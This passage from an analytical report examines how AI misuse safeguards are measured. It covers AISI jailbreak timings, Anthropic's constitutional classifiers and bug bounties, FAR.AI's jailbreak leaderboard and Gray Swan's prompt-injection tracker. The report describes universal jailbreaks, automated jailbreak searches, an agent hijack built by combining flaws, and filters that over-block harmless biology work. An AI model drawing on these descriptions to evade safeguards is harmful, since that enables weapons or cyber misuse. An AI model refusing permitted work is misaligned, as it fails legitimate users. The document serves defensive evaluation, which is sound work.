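| The same jailbreak, but the developer patches it after every three answers | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| A published universal jailbreak that keeps working | 1.00 | 0.90 |

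Halving the hours needed to evade the safeguards or doubling the number of attackers doubles the increase in risk. It matters far more whether attackers must spend those hours on every request or only once. The increase in risk is more than five times as large when attackers can find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours as when they need 12 hours for each request. A one-off search would have to take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, to give as much protection as 12 hours per request. If the developer notices the jailbreak, patching it quickly restores nearly all the protection by forcing the attacker to start again.

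### The threshold and the response

Clymer and colleagues pair the risk estimate with three policies. The developer doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. It continues red-teaming after release. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

With a threshold of 0.2 extra attacks per year, the developer in the numerical example could release its assistant at an expected increase of 0.15. If somebody then published a universal jailbreak and the developer took a month to stop it, the expected increase over the whole year would be 0.21, just above the threshold. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards, risk crossed the threshold only after three months. The difference between the two results depends on how quickly attackers can turn better answers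 into harm. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and leave open how to handle threats that take only days or need only a few requests.

They also call their risk model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Their outline offers only expert assessment as evidence that the harmful requests are representative and that the risk model errs on the side of caution. A developer could measure jailbreaking time carefully and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten because its experts misjudged how many people would try. The calculation is most useful for comparing safeguards, because many of those errors affect both sides of the comparison.

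### How long AISI took to find universal jailbreaks

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The time needed to find them varied greatly.

| Comparison | Field | Expert time |
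|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, then more than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, 2025 | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours |
| One model in different fields, 2025 | Biological misuse and other harmful requests | About 5 hours and about 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |

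The best-known result is a roughly 40-fold increase in the effort needed to jailbreak two unnamed models released six months apart. The tester only had to find and apply a publicly known attack for the earlier model, but had to develop a new one for the later model. AISI attributes the progress to added layers of protection, such as classifiers, and to developers' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks. It cautions that the comparison measured how often the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

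A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the change as a 40-fold improvement between model generations. That description is too general, because AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and fields are measured. A developer can protect its model well against biological misuse and leave it open to other harmful requests, so a claim about "the model's safeguards" needs to name the field. The approximate times in the middle rows of the table come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's testing team.

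More capable models aren't automatically better at resisting jailbreaks. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A developer that makes its model more dangerous therefore has to improve its safeguards as well.

OpenAI reported that AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over several turns. The jailbreak took 6 hours, which can't be compared directly with the 7 hours for biological misuse because the models, fields and requests were different. But Davies gave a time of 10 minutes for non-biological requests to another model, so the 6 hours suggest that at least one developer had extended serious protection to cyber misuse. OpenAI has since reported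 that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate on a fixed set of requests doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a request that works.

### Joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic

Through its agreements with developers, AISI can help fix jailbreaks as well as publish them. Davies says his team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic also red-teamed itself. In both cases AISI found several attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the arrangement as joint red-teaming of biological safeguards with rapid feedback. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that also includes safeguard testing.

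Repeated access lets testers check whether a repair works, but AISI could not do this for GPT-5.5's final safeguards. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI reported the jailbreak, but the version it gave AISI to test had a configuration problem. OpenAI said that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside red-teaming campaigns. AISI's jailbreak may have used a different weakness, so this result does not show that it was fixed. An agreement could require a successful retest before release.

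Long access can also help testers find ways to combine flaws, as a case from AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, shows. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. It later combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and in about half of its attempts it could take over the computer systems the agent was using. A jailbreak specialist or conventional penetration tester working alone might have missed the combination.

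These partnerships remain voluntary, so a developer can decline a test or limit what AISI sees. The public often learns the result from the developer's own account.

### Experts, novices and single searches

AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert's 7 hours to develop a similar attack, so its measurements should understate how much the safeguards delay the novices considered in the safety case. Experts also bring knowledge from earlier tests. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said that his team's methods had grown more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. Even if the same testers took 7 hours again a year later, the safeguards might have improved considerably, because the testers would have improved too.

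AISI also gives only one time for each model, but the time needed to find a jailbreak probably depends a good deal on luck. If search times follow an exponential distribution, as waits for random events do, one 7-hour search is consistent at the 95% confidence level with an average of anywhere from about 2 to 276 hours. On the same assumption, a 40-fold difference between two single searches could reflect almost no real difference or one of more than 1,500-fold. A known attack worked on the earlier model but the later one required a new attack, which is better evidence of progress than the exact ratio. Having several teams work independently on each model would give much more reliable figures.

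Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team at least as strong as the novices. The developer hires contractors who have evaded safeguards before and pays them a bonus for success. The contractors hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder might not want to delay a release. A public bounty adds people with other approaches. Red-teamers can use anything a novice could, including the internet, crowd workers and a cash budget, and experts adjust the results to account for illegal methods the team can't try. These measures help, but the developer compares its red team with the average novice, and the most successful attacker in a large population may be far from average.

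### When somebody publishes the method

If one skilled person finds a jailbreak and posts it, thousands of novices can use it. In the numerical example, this raises the added risk from 0.15 to 0.90. The risk model also treats attempts as independent, but a widely shared jailbreak helps many attackers at once. It could also attract more attackers, whereas the simulation of a sudden failure assumes that the number of attempts stays the same.

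AISI and its co-authors address this mainly by maintaining safeguards after release. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching the internet for jailbreaks and to have a budget to buy them. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. The seller can still sell the jailbreak to others, but buying it lets the developer fix the weakness while few people have it. Developers can't fix a model this way if its weights are public, because users can keep running the old version.

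In September 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far vulnerability disclosure could be adapted to AI safeguards. In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. The same delay would help with jailbreaks, and a bounty gives finders a reason to accept it. However, the fix is less dependable for jailbreaks, because retraining a classifier on a reported jailbreak may block only that version and similar ones, whereas a software patch can remove the faulty code. Those running a disclosure programme should therefore test variations of the jailbreak before closing the report.

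### When AI does the searching

The number of hours a person needs to break a safeguard is a poor measure of protection if a program can do the work overnight. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AI models can also devise their own attacks, as they did against a simulated company network described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

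The safety case allows for part of this by letting red-teamers use other AI models, as novices would. Their times therefore reflect the help that AI gives at the time of the test, and continued red-teaming should pick up later improvements. But the equation includes only the attacker's time. An automated search left running overnight would take almost none of a novice's time, so the estimated delay would be close to zero even if he couldn't afford the search. Evaluators should therefore record the human hours, the computing cost and the total time until the jailbreak is ready.

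Patching may protect some models much better than others once the cost of finding jailbreaks is included. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 and $278 on two leading models and more than $14,200 on two others. Suppose the developer patches after every three answers and each new jailbreak costs as much as the last. At $278 per jailbreak, the novice in the numerical example would pay about $930 for each week of useful work, or $11,000 for 12 weeks, well within the $30,000 limit. At $14,200, he would run out of money in his first week, before finding a third jailbreak.

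## Anthropic's red-teaming of its classifiers against jailbreaks

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required it to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4 and to show that the deployed model would withstand persistent attempts to misuse it for chemical, biological and similar weapons. For the second requirement, Anthropic relied mainly on constitutional classifiers, filters that it had already paid outsiders to attack. It has since replaced them with newer versions and tested those too.

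### From written rules to filters

The "constitution" is a list of rules about what a user may and may not get from the model. It lists harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic turned these rules into training data. The researchers used a model without safety training to write requests in every category and answer them. They then had the results translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers would also learn what to let through. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data.

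In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's request and a second read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the service cut the answer off.

Anthropic focused the filters on universal jailbreaks because it expects that making a weapon would take a novice weeks or months and require dozens of detailed answers, which have to be correct because a novice can't check them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, but universal jailbreaks are dangerous because success on one question makes success on the next more likely.

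Anthropic does not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to keep users from learning individual, widely available facts. Its protection is therefore weaker against someone who needs little help, such as a trained chemist stuck on one step.

### Two early tests

The first two tests show how much a result depends on the test's rules. They do not measure Anthropic's current protection, because it did not put the classifiers tested into regular service.

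To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten harmful questions and could earn up to $15,000 per jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One appeared to, but a software error had let through part of an answer after the classifier flagged it.

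The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that refused everything would have passed the test perfectly, so the result is weak evidence that a filter customers would accept could resist jailbreaks.

To grade partial answers, Anthropic had a model list the details in answers given without the filter and count how many appeared in each submission. A submission succeeded if it scored at least half as much as an unfiltered answer. Participants exploited this by producing very long answers, which picked up more points, and by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading had been the weakest part of the system. These tricks made the filter look worse than it was, but the threshold may also have hidden some danger, because a novice may be able to look up the missing details elsewhere, making a partial answer more useful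 than its score suggests. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unfiltered answer, no participant got answers to more than six questions across all their reports. However, Anthropic paid participants for reaching half the detail, so they had little reason to go further.

Anthropic then built a more practical version. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

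The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the 339 include only people who got past the classifiers on the first question. Four people eventually completed all eight questions, each spending an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

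Nobody completed the challenge in the first five days. If Anthropic had ended it then, it would have reported thousands of hours of attempts without a success. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, so the later success may be due to the prize money as well as the extra time.

The rewards were modest when averaged over everyone's work. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the prototype test, or about $20 per estimated hour, and about $15 per hour for the public challenge. Somebody who can earn far more from other security work, or by selling a jailbreak, has little financial reason to take part. But in some ways the participants had an easier task than a criminal would. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge, though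 it could have fixed them in normal use.

### The evidence for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic said it could not reliably quantify the risk of misuse, so it interpreted the ASL-3 requirement to mean placing "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. As with the requirement for protecting the weights, this does not define what test result would count as a pass.

The version of the classifiers that Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of attacks that had succeeded in earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. Both tests used known attacks, so the results show only that Anthropic had learned from past ones.

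People also attacked the new version, through a bounty and other red-teaming, and found several jailbreaks. Anthropic says most of these produced much worse answers than an unguarded model would give, and that it had a remedy for each. This testing is the most relevant to the released model, but Anthropic published the fewest details about it and does not report the number of participants or hours.

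The earlier human tests are only a rough substitute for testing the classifiers in production. Anthropic made the production classifiers smaller and tuned them to refuse fewer harmless requests, and it acknowledges that either change could make them easier to evade. Tests of a classifier also don't cover platforms where it isn't running, such as the contractor platforms that Anthropic left unfiltered until April 2026.

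Anthropic tested whether a known jailbreak would help novices plan how to obtain an infectious virus. It gave 24 novices up to 16 hours for the task. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. This experiment is more informative than a checklist, but groups of eight can reveal only large differences, and the jailbreak group had technical problems and was given an extra day because of them. Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the model's answers less.

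On seven of the public challenge's eight questions, successful jailbreaks had checklist scores well below the unguarded model's on average, partly because participants moved on as soon as they passed a question. On the remaining question, the jailbreaks scored slightly higher than the unguarded model, 4.8 against 4.4.

### The newer classifiers

Further testing showed that attackers could evade the 2025 design by making a request or an answer look harmless when read on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had one classifier read the answer together with the request. This exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it that examines everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

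In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines both results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. For human testing, the researchers raised the maximum reward to $35,000. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model.

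| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight | Cost relative to 2025 design | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well documented, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. In the researchers' comparison, the production version refuses about a third less often than the 2025 design, but more often than either intermediate version.

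The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than it looks in the table. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. At the 2025 design's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage version's rate, the chance of one or none would have been 48%. The true uncertainty is greater, because the queries were not independent and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

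### From few jailbreaks to "robust enough"

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the production version holds only if such a jailbreak must get answers to all eight questions. In a footnote, however, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. The high-risk jailbreak got answers to at least six of the eight, so it arguably qualifies.

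Another footnote gives stronger evidence against relying on a bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak. In 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The total hours of red-teaming also don't show how long each person tried. A hundred people who each try for 17 hours produce 1,700 hours, but none of them reaches the 30 hours that the one successful attack took. The number of people who try for more than 30 hours would be more informative than the total.

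Even if all 183 participants in the prototype test had made a full attempt and failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, at 95% confidence. A thousand similar people could then include 16 who succeed, and any one of them could publish the method. The tests do support the narrower conclusion that finding a universal jailbreak now takes most people far more work than copying one from the internet. Whether this is robust enough depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and fixes the jailbreaks that people do find.

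### Tests of current Claude models

Anthropic's more recent filters cover more than weapons. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which is the use of one model's answers to train another. When the cyber classifiers detect a restricted request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. SecurityWeek reported that testers in an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and that independent red teams had found no critical way around the filters.

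Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* describes a second dispute, over a case where the model refused to review faulty code for security flaws but agreed to repair it, and then wrote scripts to test the repairs. The US government responded to a report of this with an export ban, and Anthropic temporarily disabled the model for everyone. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who said she was the only outside expert to have read the report, called the model's behaviour ordinary defensive work, not a jailbreak. Defenders and attackers often need the same answer in cybersecurity, so testers have to agree on what counts as harmful before they can interpret a jailbreak success rate.

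When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a bounty for cyber jailbreaks and published a scale for rating their severity. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, explains that severity depends on how easily others could discover the method, how easily they could turn it into a tool, and how many new capabilities it unlocks. This improves on a yes-or-no rating, which would count a trick that works on one prompt the same as one that removes every restriction.

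Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, says that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Testers may have found less severe ones. The model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cyber filters because the model is more capable. Anthropic expects the cyber filters to keep blocking some harmless work, though they produce fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5's did at launch. Claude Sonnet 5, which is much less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest models, has lighter safeguards.

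Classifiers that rarely refuse requests on average can still heavily burden particular users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi complained that a "comically" broad range of biology questions caused Fable 5 to hand over to the older model. Puresource News reported early data in which at most 5% of sessions involved such a handover. Better filters can reduce this burden. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, the share of tasks on one coding benchmark that triggered the safety classifiers fell from 42% for Fable 5 to 5% for Opus 5, with little change in measured robustness. Developers should report such figures separately for biologists and security staff, alongside red-teaming results.

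### When a jailbreak gets past the filters

In May 2025 Anthropic described four further measures for finding and repairing jailbreaks. The tests in the table are suggestions, except for running the monitors on bounty traffic, which Anthropic said it would do.

| Measure | What it adds | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline monitoring | Stronger, slower classifiers look for jailbreaks that the live filters missed | Run them on bounty traffic and on attacks unknown to their builders; count how many successful jailbreaks they flag |
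| Bug bounty | Outsiders earn $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak | Give participants a classifier with a known weakness; time the first report |
| Threat intelligence | Contractors search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials | Post a harmless decoy; time how long it takes them to notice |
| Rapid response | Anthropic retrains the classifiers on variations of a reported jailbreak | Report a new jailbreak without warning; time the repair on every product, then try variations |

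The top bounty of $26,000 works out to $520 an hour if a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, though only for people who succeed. Anthropic said it would check whether the bounty is high enough by comparing its rewards with black-market prices.

Anthropic has published the most evidence about rapid response. It divided about 16,000 prompts from the prototype test by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of prompts in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, but deploying the new classifier could take days. The share of legitimate questions wrongly blocked in a set on advanced biology also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same programme, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. A harder test would train the classifier on some participants' attacks and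 evaluate it on those of others.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it expected these measures to limit highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to at most one day in every five to ten, which allows up to 73 days a year. It considered this acceptable mainly because it expected attackers to need help over weeks or months. Yet an attacker could prepare dozens of questions in advance and ask them all in a day. In Anthropic's experiment, novices with an unguarded model produced significantly better plans after at most 16 hours. Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one, and the company acknowledged that it was uncertain about brief access. Researchers could test this by giving novices an unguarded model for one day and then measuring their progress over several weeks without it.

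Automated searches such as AISI's have defeated strong deployed classifiers, but a search may trigger the classifiers many times before it succeeds, so defenders can look for signs of one across multiple conversations. After the public challenge, Anthropic suggested investigating users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and updating the classifiers if it found a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues propose generating better training data through automated red-teaming and training the models themselves to resist disguised requests. They also recommend regular human red-teaming and tests of the complete service, because software errors can have the same effect as a jailbreak. To test the monitoring of users, a red team could run an automated search from ordinary accounts and record whether Anthropic intervenes before the search finds a working jailbreak.

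## Public comparisons of safeguards by FAR.AI and Gray Swan

Anthropic measured each new set of classifiers mainly against its predecessor. That shows whether the company is improving, but not whether its model is harder to misuse than a competitor's. The research organisation GovAI says in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. Two outside groups published comparisons in 2026. In July, FAR.AI, a US research nonprofit, ran the same jailbreaks against four leading models. In December, the security company Gray Swan opened a public tracker covering many more.

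### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request itself, and the rest strengthen it, disguise it or follow up on the model's first answer. The researchers adapted the techniques because developers often block the exact prompts that circulate online. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

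A program drew 1,000 combinations of techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more from techniques that tend to work. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 harmful requests. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than 4. The remaining combinations had to work on at least half of another 24 requests before being tried on all 72. A combination that worked on at least three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

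Automated graders judged whether an answer complied, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful content expected. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The graders missed 33% in biology and 11% in cyber. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the test. Ten biology jailbreaks did pass against Grok 4.3, an older model, so passing was possible. Still, finding no jailbreak that passes is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber.

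### Results for the four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

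Each jailbreak in the table was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI wrote in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain it tested. This overstates the result, because the full report records no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Random search also found no universal biology jailbreak for Gemini.

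FAR.AI calculated the first two costs by dividing what it had spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. It also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak, adjusting for near-duplicates. The two estimates can differ widely. A cyber jailbreak for Grok costs $24 by the first method and $206 by the second. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the first method, but the most expensive by the second among the four domains where FAR.AI found jailbreaks. The models rank in the same order by both methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

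FAR.AI promised to add new models as they appeared, but it does not seem to have published a later edition by early December. By then all four developers had released newer models, so the table shows the safeguards as they were in July.

### What "more than $14,200" means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT, so it could not divide its spending by the number found and used the 3/n bound instead. After 1,000 failures with randomly drawn combinations, the share that would work is at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who draws at random would therefore need at least about 330 tries on average, and FAR.AI estimated what those would cost. The average cost is higher if working combinations are rarer, and if none exist, the search would never succeed.

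The bound applies to an average, so an individual attacker could find a jailbreak for less. If the true average were $14,200, someone who spent $1,420 would have about a 10% chance of success. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200.

Even a success rate of 0.3% among more than 100 million combinations would mean at least 300,000 working jailbreaks.

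The calculation leaves out the 500 expert combinations because one person chose them for looking promising, so they are not a random sample. They may still be the better evidence, since 77% of them were universal jailbreaks against Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. All of them failed against Claude and GPT, which is impressive, but nobody can turn that result into a percentage.

Timm and colleagues give the same figure, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. The figure mainly reflects the limit of the search, so it cannot show which of those safeguards is strongest.

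### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a standard along with the results. A developer meets version 1.0 if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets its model to help with the weapons and cyberattacks covered by the test. FAR.AI chose attacks that other developers already defend against. It recommends several independent layers of protection, such as filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals.

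FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because a model that fails is open to widely available techniques, which its developer could have blocked with defences that competitors use, while a model that passes may still be open to attacks the standard omits. The largest omission is attacks that adapt to the model's replies, such as AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which FAR.AI left out because running them on this scale would have cost too much.

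Tests of GPT-5.5 show how far testing can go beyond the standard's minimum. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested the model around the end of June, but AISI's experts had found one for cyber misuse in April after 6 hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests, so the teams may not have attacked the same defences. AISI also used a kind of search that the standard does not require.

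FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying a model, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. A minimum standard suits both uses. But version 1.0 sets the same minimum for every model, so developers can't use it to work out how much more protection a more capable model needs, as capability tiers are meant to let them do.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs public competitions to break AI models. Its tracker had 17 benchmarks at launch, 12 of them developed with the chip maker Nvidia (Gray Swan, 2026). Some measure resistance to misuse, and others measure the behaviour of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

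For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This was 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's results, because FAR.AI counted only methods that worked on most requests in a domain.

Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one of 15 prompt injection attacks succeeds, whether a person or another AI model wrote the hidden instructions. iAfrica gives the results for the two best models and the worst, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a result for Moonshot's Kimi. The last column is a calculation that assumes the attempts are independent.

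| Model | Success within 15 attacks | Implied success per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.155% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 0.169% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | 17.4% |

A model can resist jailbreaks well but prompt injection poorly. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in a comparison that Anthropic published using Gray Swan's benchmark, prompt injections succeeded against it 20% of the time within 15 attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a rate of 2% for Claude Opus 5. A ranking based on weapons questions is therefore of little use to a buyer who wants an agent to read email.

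### From 15 attempts to one

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 15 is P = 1 − (1 − p)^15. The per-attempt rates in the table come from solving for p, which gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/15). This converts 2.3% to about 0.15% and 94.3% to about 17%.

The 15 attempts are probably not independent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes them as different attacks, but different attacks can rely on the same trick, and a model that detects the trick will resist them all. Some tasks also expose an agent more than others. The published figures for Claude Opus 5 are consistent with this. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, which would give 3% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 2%. Rounding doesn't account for the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds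 to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

When some tasks are much easier to attack than others, the formula underestimates the average success rate of a single attempt, so Nemotron's true rate per attack is probably above 17%.

The assumption matters even more for predictions beyond 15 attempts. Suppose Gemini 4 Argon fails every time on 2.3% of tasks and never on the rest. An attacker with 150 attempts at one task would still succeed only 2.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the rate would rise to 21%. Gray Swan would have to publish results for several numbers of attempts before anyone could tell which case is closer to the truth.

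Gray Swan's November competition provides further evidence that successes cluster. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. At that rate, someone who sent 160 independent messages would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Yet 74% of participants had no successes, and the rest averaged 133 each. Many participants may have sent only a few messages, but those who found a working method probably also used it repeatedly.

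### Models whose weights anyone can download

Nemotron and Kimi are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. FAR.AI tested only closed models, which customers reach through the developer's service. In a closed service, much of the protection can come from software around the model. For example, in Anthropic's tests of browser agents using Claude Opus 5, 3.7% of prompt injections succeeded against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic switched on a scanner for incoming material and a filter for dangerous actions, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

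Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without such software. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that these users can train away the model's refusals, and that the developer can neither see what they do nor recall the model.

What testers should measure depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its own staff wants to keep the model's protections, so it needs to know how well the downloaded model resists attack before anyone adds filters. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, gave this as a reason for testing open-weight models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them for the technology company Cisco and found weaknesses in all eight.

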